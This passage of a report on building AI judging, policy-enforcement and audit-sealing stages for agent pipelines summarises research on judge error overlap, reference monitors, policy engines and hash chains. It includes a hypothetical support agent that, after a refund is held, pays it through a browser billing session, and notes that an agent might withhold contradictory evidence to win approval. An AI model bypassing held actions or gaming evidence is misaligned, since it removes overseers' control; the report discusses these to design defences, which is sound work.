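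These figures give a false acceptance rate if the judge answers the question itself and compares answers. Such a judge passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If it gets half of the worker's failed questions wrong too, and 60 per cent of those wrong answers match, it passes 30 per cent of the worker's errors. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because they marked right answers wrong when they didn't know the answer themselves. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

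Most judges review finished work instead of answering a question. Song (2026) tested this kind of review directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude in the conversation that had produced the work, Claude in a fresh session, and three models from OpenAI and Google. Song ran 900 review sessions.

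Reviewing in a fresh session made little difference. Song scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that matched one. Claude scored 27.1 per cent in the original conversation and 28.6 per cent in a fresh one, although the fresh session also lacked the original request. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 per cent, which was not significantly higher. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude. Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7 per cent.

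One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 per cent), a statistically significant difference. However, on the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many errors as the mixed pair (76 against 82). The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, whether or not it tended to miss different errors.

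The mixed pair also missed more of the same errors than chance would produce. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, the two reviewers would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65.

Song's data warrant some caution. A program determined whether a reviewer had found an error, partly by comparing the reviewer's words with a Korean description, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. This may have lowered Claude's score and exaggerated the benefit of mixing models. The data also lack the raw output of the Claude sessions, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes Claude makes unprompted, which it may be more likely to overlook. Han cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed 64.5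 per cent of their own errors on average, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

A third comparison looks more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave judges a long research report or a log of a coding agent's work and asked whether the work met one given requirement. The errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1 per cent on research reports and 20.6 per cent on coding logs. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

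### Why these figures don't line up

The three measurements are of different things, so the figures of 60 per cent in 2025 and 16 per cent in 2026 don't show that shared errors fell.

| Source | What it compares | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two models answering the same question | Matching wrong answers, among questions both got wrong | 42% and 60% |
| Song | Two reviewers of the same text | Errors both found, among errors either found | 41% |
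| Peng and colleagues | Judges applying the same requirement | Wrong verdicts that the judges share | 16% and 21% |

Kim and colleagues consider only questions that both models got wrong, so their figure does not measure how often both are wrong. Song measures overlap among the errors that reviewers caught, so two reviewers could have a low overlap and still both miss the most dangerous errors. Peng and colleagues count false alarms as well as misses.

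Overlap also depends on how often the judges are wrong. Suppose two weak judges each miss 60 of 100 errors, independently. Both will miss about 36 of the 84 errors that at least one of them misses, an overlap of 43 per cent. Two strong judges that each miss 10 errors independently will share about 1 miss out of 19, or 5 per cent. The weak judges overlap more even though neither pair's misses are correlated.

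The overlaps of 16 and 21 per cent are less reassuring when compared with chance. The three models' error rates averaged about 7 per cent on research reports and 13 per cent on coding logs, with met and unmet requirements weighted equally. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors that either model made, independent judges with those error rates would overlap by roughly 4 and 7 per cent. On that reading, the leading judges share errors about three to four times as often as chance would predict.

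Pipeline designers need to measure the share of the worker's natural errors that their own judge passes, which none of these figures gives. If they use two judges, they also need to measure how many of the errors missed by the first are caught by the second. In the worked example, 60 wrong answers get past the first judge. If a second judge catches 40 of them and passes 95 per cent of right answers, confidence rises from 93 to 97 per cent. If it catches only 5, adding it achieves little.

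### What the judge has to see

An independent judge can still miss an error if it lacks the information needed to detect it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it objected because one gave a price range per square foot.

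Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested judges on seven public datasets, varying the information the judge received while keeping the model and scoring the same. A "blind" judge received the output, sometimes with the question, and an "informed" judge also received the material the output had to be consistent with.

One test compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 human-labelled claims. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims the judge flagged and the share of good claims it left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of judge made very little difference to accuracy compared with providing the document.

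This bears directly on arifOS, where a stronger model in the judge's seat would still have only the agent's one-sentence description of the action.

Giving the judge more material doesn't always make it more accurate. On news summaries, the blind judge flagged 80 per cent of correct sentences as errors. Providing the article reduced this to 31 per cent, but adding a correct summary written by a person raised it to 70 per cent, apparently because the judge treated a sentence as suspect if that summary didn't mention the same point. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

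The summaries also show why a builder needs the pass rates for both correct and wrong sentences. The judge passed 69 per cent of correct sentences and 16 per cent of wrong ones when given only the article, and 30 and 7 per cent when also given the reference. The ratio is slightly over 4 in both cases, so a pass is about equally strong evidence that a sentence is correct, but the judge with the reference would send back more than twice as many correct sentences.

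Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11 per cent of the text. It found 90.8 per cent of the marked errors, compared with 92.7 per cent when it had the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for each reported error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The false-alarm rate was 12.4 for a judge with no source and 20.9 for a judge given the source for a different question, so a retrieval mistake can make a judge worse than having no source.

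Bad feedback can also damage good work. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements a program could check, such as length or format. The answers met 84 per cent of these requirements before revision.

| Feedback before revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Blind judge's report | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% |
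| Exact list of failures from the program | 90% |

The blind judge's feedback fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the answers had already met. On a smaller set, further rounds made the answers even worse. This judge had not seen the task, which is an unusually harsh condition. But when it saw the user's request without the specific requirements, its feedback still lowered the pass rate by 8 percentage points. Cognitive Core's case B001, where a challenge led the system to abandon a correct draft, may be an example of the same problem.

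Seeing the source didn't always help. On arithmetic problems, the informed Gemini judge's reports lowered the share of correct solutions from 88 to 86 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same role raised it. Gains on long documents were very small. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before most of the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the stated bar. Their broad finding about missing sources is well supported, but their theory is less reliable for predicting the size of an effect on a new task.

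### Should the judge check one action or a whole plan?

Judging a long stretch of work in one call is cheaper, and it might seem safer because the judge can see how the actions fit together. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested whether it is. (This is Yuchen Han, not the Jiangang Han who modelled repeated checks.)

One study took correct plans for agents that handle retail orders or operate several everyday apps, and replaced one action in each plan with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as exchanging an order for an item the customer hadn't requested. The judge saw either the altered plan or the original, never both. It reviewed 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 consecutive planned actions, always ending at the same point, so the number of actions changed while the error stayed the same.

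Their score is the share of bad plans that the judge rejects minus the share of good plans that it rejects. A judge that rejects everything scores 0, as does one that rejects nothing. These are the results for two of the six judges on the retail plans:

| Actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B: bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Score | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Score |
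|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

All six judges did best when reviewing one or two actions, in both settings. Longer reviews caught more errors, but the judges were rejecting almost everything, though on the app plans not every judge rejected everything.

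The main reason seems to be missing information. A judge that reviews eight planned actions together does so before any of them has run, so it lacks the lookup results that later actions depend on. When Han and colleagues repeated the retail test with Llama and supplied the results from a correct run, rejections of good eight-action plans fell from 93.5 to 29.0 per cent, and the score rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Reviewing two actions together was still best, but most of the loss was gone. Asking a model to predict the missing results recovered almost none of the loss at eight actions.

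The saving from longer reviews was also small. Going from two actions to eight saved about 246 tokens per action.

The retail figures for good plans come from only 31 examples, and judges rejected an agent's real drafts less often than they rejected these reference plans. The exact best length could easily change with another task. The result also covers only plans that had not been executed, so it doesn't show that a judge should ignore a long record of actions already taken.

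Peng and colleagues compared judges that applied several checklist requirements in one call with judges that applied them one at a time. On research reports, combining requirements made little consistent difference. On coding logs, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than 10 points. The logs were the same length either way, so the loss came from asking for several decisions at once.

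### Design rules for a judging stage

A good test of a judge uses mistakes that the pipeline's own worker has made and runs the judge at least twice on each. It also needs a reasonably large sample. With 50 known errors and an observed false acceptance rate of 30 per cent, the uncertainty is about 13 percentage points either way, and with 200 errors it is about 6. If the worker is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, finding 200 errors means having people label about 10,000 answers, which may be why builders so rarely report the false acceptance rate. Planted errors require less labelling and can show that a judge is bad, but they can't show that it catches the mistakes the worker makes on its own.

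A judge should have the rules that apply and the passages behind each claim, with each passage labeled so that the judge can cite it in an objection. The judge should also retrieve the records an action would affect itself, since the worker's summary of them may contain the error. In a pipeline that takes real actions, the agent can run its harmless lookups first, then submit each consequential action with the results attached. This follows from the experiments on planned actions, though nobody seems to have tested that exact arrangement.

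Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge is a cheap way to reduce noise in its verdicts. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, so beyond that point the money is better spent on a different model, a different source of evidence or a test in code. Any of these should be added only if it catches errors that the existing judge misses.

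The wording of the judge's prompt also needs testing. When Peng and colleagues told judges to demand that each requirement be met explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding logs and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. A prompt that makes one model suitably careful may make its replacement a worse judge, so changing the model means measuring both pass rates again.

When a judge objects, the pipeline should keep the original draft and recheck the evidence before changing the answer. It should do the same when several agents support the objection, because the medical teams often deferred to an agent's role. If a program can check the disputed point, the program's result should settle it.

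### Where a model is the best judge available

Many important questions have no such program. No fixed test can determine whether a report deals with the strongest objection to its conclusion, or whether a letter explains a refusal in terms the recipient can follow. People can judge these things, but slowly. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 output-requirement pairs, with two groups labelling each pair independently.

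Their results are also the strongest evidence for model judges. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7 per cent, about the same as the human annotators' average of 94.5 per cent. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the humans. The comparison may slightly favour the humans, because the final labels came from resolving the annotators' own disagreements.

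If the best judge's errors on research reports were evenly split between false passes and false rejections, a pass would multiply the odds that the work is right by about 18. A worker that was right 80 per cent of the time would then be right in almost 99 per cent of the cases that passed, which is a real improvement for one model call.

But these were favourable conditions. Each call asked for a yes-or-no decision on one requirement, and the judge had the full output in front of it. Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence. Most of the outputs also came from models other than the three leading judges, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model reviews its own work. A builder can recreate much of this by splitting "Is this a good report?" into narrow questions and giving them to a model that didn't write the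 report. Some important qualities can't be split this way, and the judge's accuracy on those is unknown.

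## What can stop an action besides a model's verdict?

A judge model only returns text, however accurate it is. If it rejects a refund but the agent can still pay it, the verdict is only advice. A verdict stops an action only if the person or program that controls the tool acts on it.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers separate deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. A policy decision point decides whether the rules permit the request. A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and lets the request through only if the decision point has approved it. In an office, the list of people allowed into the server room is used to decide who may enter, and the lock on the door enforces that decision.

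arifOS describes itself as a policy decision point. Its enforcement point is A-FORGE, the separate program that carries out approved actions. In Cognitive Core, a model makes the decision in the govern step, and code enforces it.

Keeping the policy separate from the reviewing agent can limit the damage from a bad judgement. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) found that an independently held policy prevented unauthorised actions after the reviewing agent's judgement had failed.

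*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical enforcement cycle. When the agent issues a tool call, a monitor suspends it, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids the new state, the monitor discards the call and sends the agent an explanation. Otherwise the tool runs and the monitor updates its record.

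A monitor that checks the state an action would produce can enforce rules that cover more than one action. Suppose an agent may refund at most $1,000 a day and has already refunded $900. Another $200 refund is under the limit by itself, but the monitor blocks it because the total would reach $1,100.

### Three requirements from 1972

In 1972 James Anderson, a computer security researcher, described a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. He called it a reference monitor and set three requirements:

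1. The system always invokes it, so no request can go around it.
2. The programs it governs cannot alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to check thoroughly.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of the three requirements. If the rule is "never pay more than $500", for example, the model may not follow it, other text in the prompt may change its effect, and nobody can inspect billions of weights to confirm that it will hold.

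A separate model judge does somewhat better. Code can call it before every action, which meets the first requirement as long as the agent has no other way to act. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the judge reads material the agent wrote, which can influence the verdict even if the agent can't edit the judge's instructions. A language model clearly fails the third requirement.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, illustrates the second and third requirements. The agent may ask the monitor to run a tool, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals. A small core program checks each call, and its functions have mathematical proofs. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies for the core and passes calls to it, so people still have to check that code by other means.

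arifOS is much harder to check. Its software inventory lists 903 packages. On 29 October 2026 the running system reported that 12 of its 13 floors were passing. The audit of 11 October, which listed seven floors as unmeasured, had found only two passing and four failing, including the floors for injected instructions and the human veto. Repairs between the two dates may explain part of the difference. The project calls the audit independent, but it also acknowledges that no external reviewer has published findings.

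### When the agent has another route

Suppose a company puts arifOS in front of its payment system and gives the payment password only to A-FORGE. The support agent also has a web browser logged in to the company's billing site. The agent proposes a $5,000 refund, receives HOLD, and issues the refund through the billing site, even though every part of arifOS has worked as designed. The agent needn't have bad intent, since a model trying to finish a task may try another tool when the first one doesn't work.

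Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found that access checks sit in individual tools, so another route can stay open.

The simplest remedy is to give credentials for the payment system only to the enforcement point. The agent can then propose any action, but none of its other tools can make a payment. arifOS can't arrange this by itself, and according to its documentation, it doesn't replace authentication or sandboxing (confining a program to a restricted environment).

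Another remedy is to put the check at a point that all routes pass through. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host computer, at the layer that handles everything entering and leaving the agent's isolated environment. There it also receives actions that the agent doesn't declare, which a monitor attached to the tool-calling software would miss.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out in a survey of such systems that where the boundary sits determines both what a monitor can observe and what it can block. Moving the boundary outwards probably leaves the monitor with less detail. A check inside the refund tool receives an amount and a customer number, whereas a check on network traffic may receive only an encrypted message to a payment provider. A careful builder might use both, with the outer check blocking unapproved destinations and the inner one applying the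 spending limit.

### How VeriWeave Govern decides

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a decision point that makes its final decision without a language model. A model may still plan the work and propose the action, which it submits as a structured request containing the actor, operation, resource, purpose, context, supporting evidence and time.

The program finds every rule that matches the request. Each rule has an outcome (allow, review or deny) and may require particular types of evidence. The program then combines the results in a fixed order:

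1. If any matching rule denies the action, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches at all, the answer is review.
3. Otherwise, the answer is allow.

Suppose a shop allows refunds under $500 if there is a receipt, sends larger refunds to a manager, and denies all refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud. A $200 refund goes through with a receipt and goes to review without one. If the account is under investigation, the program denies the refund even with a valid receipt, whichever rule it reads first. A request to change the customer's loyalty status matches none of these rules, so it goes to review.

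The evidence has to be of the right type, so ten emails about a purchase can't replace a receipt. Even complete evidence doesn't always get an action allowed. In one of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' examples, a request to release new software comes with an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the release. The request still goes to a person because the organisation wants someone to be accountable for the decision.

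A statistical model scores each piece of evidence on features such as its authority, whether it is current and whether it has a valid signature, and the program accepts evidence that scores at least 0.76. In tests the scores separated good evidence from bad very well, but they differed from the true frequencies of good evidence by about 23 percentage points on average. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance that the evidence is good, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use the scores only to apply the cut-off.

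They also argue that an agent can never change a result from "review" to "allow" by leaving evidence out. This holds for a missing receipt, but it may fail for contradictions. If the program rejects one document because a second contradicts it, an agent that submits only the first could get a better result. The program can prevent this by fetching the evidence from the company's own records, as the proposed architecture does for items such as change tickets and security reviews.

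### Sixty thousand synthetic cases and 150 human ones

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues first tested VeriWeave on 60,000 computer-generated cases from five fields, including healthcare and financial services. Some cases had outdated, forged or contradictory evidence. The program gave the right answer in 98.9 per cent of all cases and never allowed an action that it should have reviewed or denied. They then removed one control at a time.

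| Control removed | Share of all cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Evidence requirements | 28.7% |
| Priority of deny over other outcomes | 21.2% |
| Review when no rule matches | 12.8% |
| Rules that require human review | 8.9% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.1% |

These results mainly test whether the code works. The correct answers came from the same principles about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces, so a correct program was bound to do well. The sizes of the failures also depend on how many cases of each kind the generator produced. If it had produced more contradictions, the contradiction check would probably look more important.

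The second test is more informative. The team wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules, and two people labelled them without seeing any system's answers. They agreed on every case, which suggests the scenarios were fairly clear-cut. They marked 80 as allow, 20 as review and 50 as deny.

VeriWeave agreed with both people on 120 of the 150 cases, or 80 per cent. Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google given the same facts and summaries of the official sources, agreed on 146, or 97 per cent. Neither wrongly allowed an action. In all 30 of its errors, VeriWeave sent an action to review that both people would have allowed, so reviewers would have had 50 cases to read instead of 20.

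The fault seems to lie in an overly cautious policy, not in the program that applied it. Two established rule engines, Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, applied translated versions of the policy and also made 30 errors, all of the same kind. The developers' provisional labels had also marked 30 of the 80 acceptable cases for review.

VeriWeave's advantage is that it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request, evidence and policy version, and an engineer can trace that answer to a rule. It is also quick, taking about 10 milliseconds per request in a separate test with four requests at a time. Gemma averaged 1.34 seconds on the 150 scenarios, though the two ran in different set-ups. But the comparison does not support the idea that rules are better than a model at deciding which actions people would approve.

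### One decision, four places to enforce it

VeriWeave concentrates on the decision, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) focuses more on how a company's existing systems could enforce one. In its design, one "reasoning plane" decides and four other planes carry out the decision. The reasoning plane is a policy program, not the model that does the agent's reasoning.

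Tallam's example is an agent that retrieves a quarterly report in order to summarise it.

| Plane | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Decides what the agent may do, given its plan, its authority and what it has already done | Permits the retrieval, but removes the power to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session |
| Network | Controls which services can communicate | Permits a secure connection to the document store |
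| Identity | Issues credentials | Gives the agent short-lived credentials without the power to send externally |
| Endpoint | Checks the machine or software environment | Confirms that the environment meets the required standard |
| Data | Controls which records the agent can reach | Limits the search to permitted finance documents and replaces personal details with codes |

Tallam argues that separate systems making their own decisions can miss a dangerous combination of actions. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine alone but dangerous in sequence. A firewall has no record of what the agent read earlier, whereas the reasoning plane does.

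The reasoning plane also keeps track of delegation. If a person passes a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, the last agent has only the powers that everyone in the chain holds:

effective powers = powers of the person ∩ powers of the first agent ∩ powers of the second agent

Each agent in the chain has only the permissions it shares with the person and every agent before it, so no later step can add a permission. For example, if the person can read reports, edit drafts and send email, the first agent can read and edit, and the second can only read, then the second agent and any after it can at most read.

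Tallam also attaches approval to powers. A rule that requires approval for "refunds over $500" doesn't cover an agent that issues several small credits instead. Tallam would require approval for any action that uses the power to pay out value, whatever the tool is called. Taken literally, this means a person would have to approve every $5 credit, so a shop would probably want a running total of payouts too.

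The four enforcing planes all carry out the reasoning plane's decision, so if it wrongly approves a retrieval, they will normally help carry it out. A plane can still stop an action that conflicts with its own constraints, but the planes provide much less independent checking than they would if each made its own decision. Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who controlled the reasoning plane would control every decision.

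By default, the action doesn't proceed if a plane fails to do its part. But the policy may let slower planes finish after the action has begun, and the system tries to undo the action if one of them fails. This is acceptable for a draft document but not for an email, which can't be unsent, so a builder should require every relevant plane to finish before an irreversible action begins.

The reasoning plane is meant to be able to intervene at seven points:

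1. when the agent forms a plan
2. when it retrieves material
3. when it chooses a tool
4. when it fills in the details of the call
5. when the call goes out
6. when the result comes back
7. when the system completes the record

Tallam reports that every agent framework allows a check when the agent makes a call, but few expose the plan. Staged pipelines that write out a plan before acting could help by making it available to check earlier. This would aid oversight even if the stages don't improve the answers.

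Nobody has yet evaluated a complete version of the architecture. Tallam built only the core of the decision program and simulated the agent and the four enforcing planes. In 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, the program always calculated the right powers and rejected every attempt to add one. With a policy of 32 clauses, a decision took an average of only 5 to 15 millionths of a second. The tests didn't measure how many harmful actions the full architecture would stop, or how much legitimate work it would hold up.

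### Should one failure block the action?

VeriWeave's deny rule can't be outvoted. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in FORGE, a monitor that records which earlier messages and documents may have influenced each action. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, and no other rule can then permit the email.

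The alternative is to score several qualities and average them. Suppose a refund scores 1 each for accuracy, politeness and completeness, but 0.2 for authorisation. The average is 0.8, which might pass, although the agent probably had no authority to make the payment. Averaging suits qualities that can compensate for one another, such as the clarity and depth of a report, but it is a bad way to check permission.

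When one failed check is enough to block an action, unreliable checks can stop many good actions. If each of 13 checks independently fails a good action 3 per cent of the time, together they will block about a third of good actions. Blocking on one failure therefore makes most sense for precise conditions, such as a spending limit, and much less sense for a model's rough score for empathy.

arifOS uses both methods. Its documentation states that "Floors are never averaged", and the strictest verdict does override the others. But the third floor is itself an average of three scores, for human, AI and "Earth" agreement. It uses the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

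∛(human × AI × Earth) ≥ 0.75

If the human and AI scores are both 1, the lowest Earth score that passes is about 0.42, because its cube root must be at least 0.75. For a SEAL verdict, the threshold is 0.95, so the Earth score must be at least 0.95³, or about 0.86.

The geometric mean is stricter than an ordinary average, under which an Earth score of 0.25 would pass the lower threshold if the other two scores were 1. It also gives zero if any of the three scores is zero, but two strong scores can make up for a weak one. The statement that floors are never averaged is accurate about how the floors combine, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a strong score never offsets a weak one. The formula also treats the three scores alike, so a human score of 0.43 passes the lower threshold if the AI and Earth scores are both 1. Because a human score that low can pass, it is especially important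 that the human veto, which is a separate floor, works.

The documentation also writes the combined score inconsistently, as W₃ for the lower threshold and W³ for the higher one. If W³ means the cube, the product of the three scores must reach 0.95, and so must the Earth score. The difference is probably a typing error, but anyone implementing the check would need to know which meaning was intended.

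### What rules can't do

Whether a rule applies depends on how the action is described. In arifOS's sample call to the judge, the agent labels the deletion of an audit table "standard". If the judge accepted that label, a rule for high-risk deletions might never apply. An enforcement point can reduce this problem by reading the actual tool call, including its amount and target, and refusing to run anything that differs from what the decision point approved.

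Some facts have to come from elsewhere, and they can be wrong too. *Agenra* gives the example of a company directory that returns the wrong address. The monitor looks up the recipient as its rule requires, but the message still goes to the wrong place.

The policy can also be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the policy reflects what the user wants, and the guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. FORGE can translate a policy written in ordinary English into formal rules, but the monitor will enforce a mistranslation as consistently as a correct rule. VeriWeave sends actions that match no rule to review, which protects against gaps in the rules but not against a rule that allows too much.

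Rules also work poorly for questions of meaning, such as whether a refusal letter answers the patient's complaint. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must either refuse some legitimate work or let some harmful actions through, because whether an action is legitimate often depends on intentions that nobody could have specified in advance. *Kairos* instead keeps doubtful effects in a staging area, where the system can release or discard them later. If the monitor discards one, it has to tell the agent, or the agent will carry on as though the action had happened.

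A model that can only raise the level of review, as in Cognitive Core, would not have prevented any of VeriWeave's 30 unnecessary reviews. Preventing them would take more specific rules or a model that can change a review to an allow.

In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' scenarios, letting Gemma overrule the gate would have cleared at least 29 of the 30 unnecessary reviews and released none of the 20 cases that needed a person. But 20 cases is a very small test. A model that wrongly released 14 per cent of such cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of releasing none of the 20, so a company would need to test far more cases before letting a model overrule the gate.

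## What does a sealed record prove?

A company can check whether last year's decisions were right only if it still has an accurate record of them. Builders add a sealing stage so that any later change to a verdict or its basis will show. Cognitive Core and arifOS both do this with a hash chain.

### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, a number of fixed length that a program computes from a text of any length by scrambling it in fixed steps. SHA-256, a widely used method, outputs 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a contract can therefore check years later whether a copy is identical to the original.

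A hash chain connects each entry in a ledger to the one before it. Cognitive Core's software writes out the entry's fields in a fixed order, joins this text to the previous entry's hash, and hashes the result:

hash of entry *i* = SHA-256(hash of entry *i* − 1, followed by the content of entry *i*)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the system supplies a fixed starting value. Seck gives this value as 64 zeros when describing the design, but as a short phrase when describing the code. An auditor who wrote a checking program from the formula might see a genuine ledger fail at its first entry. The slip is small, but outsiders can't run the check themselves until someone settles which value is correct.

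### A three-entry example

SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 0 × 31 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | $900 | 40 × 31 + 900 = 2,140 | 140 |
| 3 | $15 | 140 × 31 + 15 = 4,355 | 355 |

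Suppose someone changes the second refund to $90 and leaves the hashes alone. The checking program computes 40 × 31 + 90 = 1,330 and gets 330, but the ledger contains 140, so the check fails at entry 2. If the forger replaces that hash with 330, the check fails at entry 3, because 330 × 31 + 15 = 10,245, which gives 245, but the ledger contains 355. Once the forger replaces that hash too, every link is correct and the check passes.

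The toy hash has a weakness that SHA-256 doesn't. Changing $900 to $1,900 still gives 140, so the forger could make that change without changing any hash. But the forger can easily recompute the later hashes with either method, because the formula is public and needs no secret.

A chain held entirely by one party therefore can't prove that this party hasn't rewritten it or removed entries from the end. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening AI-designed genetic sequences, notes this limitation in its own log. The owner could also keep two valid versions and show them to different people.

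*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits, missing only the edit to the final event because no later event could reveal the change. It detected none of the ten forks, in which a second recorder wrote an alternative history with valid links. A dishonest operator who rebuilds the chain is more like the fork than the edits, so the 90 per cent detection rate is weak evidence that the chain would detect such an operator.

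Adding a secret key to the calculation protects the ledger from an intruder or employee who can edit the files but doesn't know the key. In a test in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), the software caught all 500 alterations made without the key. But the company running the pipeline normally has the key, so it can still rebuild the whole ledger.

### What outsiders can add

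Suppose the shop in the example emails its latest hash, 355, to an outside auditor every evening, along with the number of entries. Engineers call this external anchoring. If the shop later rewrites the second refund, its chain ends in 245, and the auditor can see that the history has changed. The auditor can also detect a deleted final entry. The hash reveals nothing about the refunds themselves.

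The anchor could also be a timestamping service, a public log that accepts only additions, or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor may do best with a timestamping service or a public log. A blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. The prototype caught all ten forks with blockchain anchoring.

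The cost depends on how often the company publishes a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At one event per second, up to the last 100 seconds of history could still be rewritten. Publishing a hash every 10 events would reduce this to 10 seconds and cost about $23 on the cheaper network. The dollar figures depend on assumed fees and exchange rates.

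Anchoring protects an entry only after its hash is published. If the shop writes a false entry and publishes the hash a minute later, the false entry has a valid anchor. An operator can also delay publication while it changes entries, so someone outside has to notice late hashes as well as wrong ones. A hash also can't restore a lost ledger.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular text. If the pipeline signs its own ledger, it can also sign a rewritten version. A signature from someone else is much more useful. If a manager signs the approval of a $900 refund with a key that the pipeline doesn't have, the pipeline can't forge the approval or move it to a different refund. But signing an old record can't show that it was unaltered before the signature, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents*.

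Separate custody means another party keeps a copy of the record or writes its own. A copy protects the contents from loss, and a record written by someone else can also show what the first one left out. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a design in which a process outside the agent's software logs every request to the model and every reply. A program then compares this log with the agent's own record. Items missing from the agent's record are omissions, and items found only there are fabrications or rewrites. *Hearsay* found that just giving readers the outside log did not improve their answers, which is a good reason to have a program make the comparison.

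### Unaltered, complete, true and right

When someone describes the record of a $900 refund as sealed, a listener might take this to mean any of four things:

1. The record is unaltered, so it still has the content that the software first wrote.
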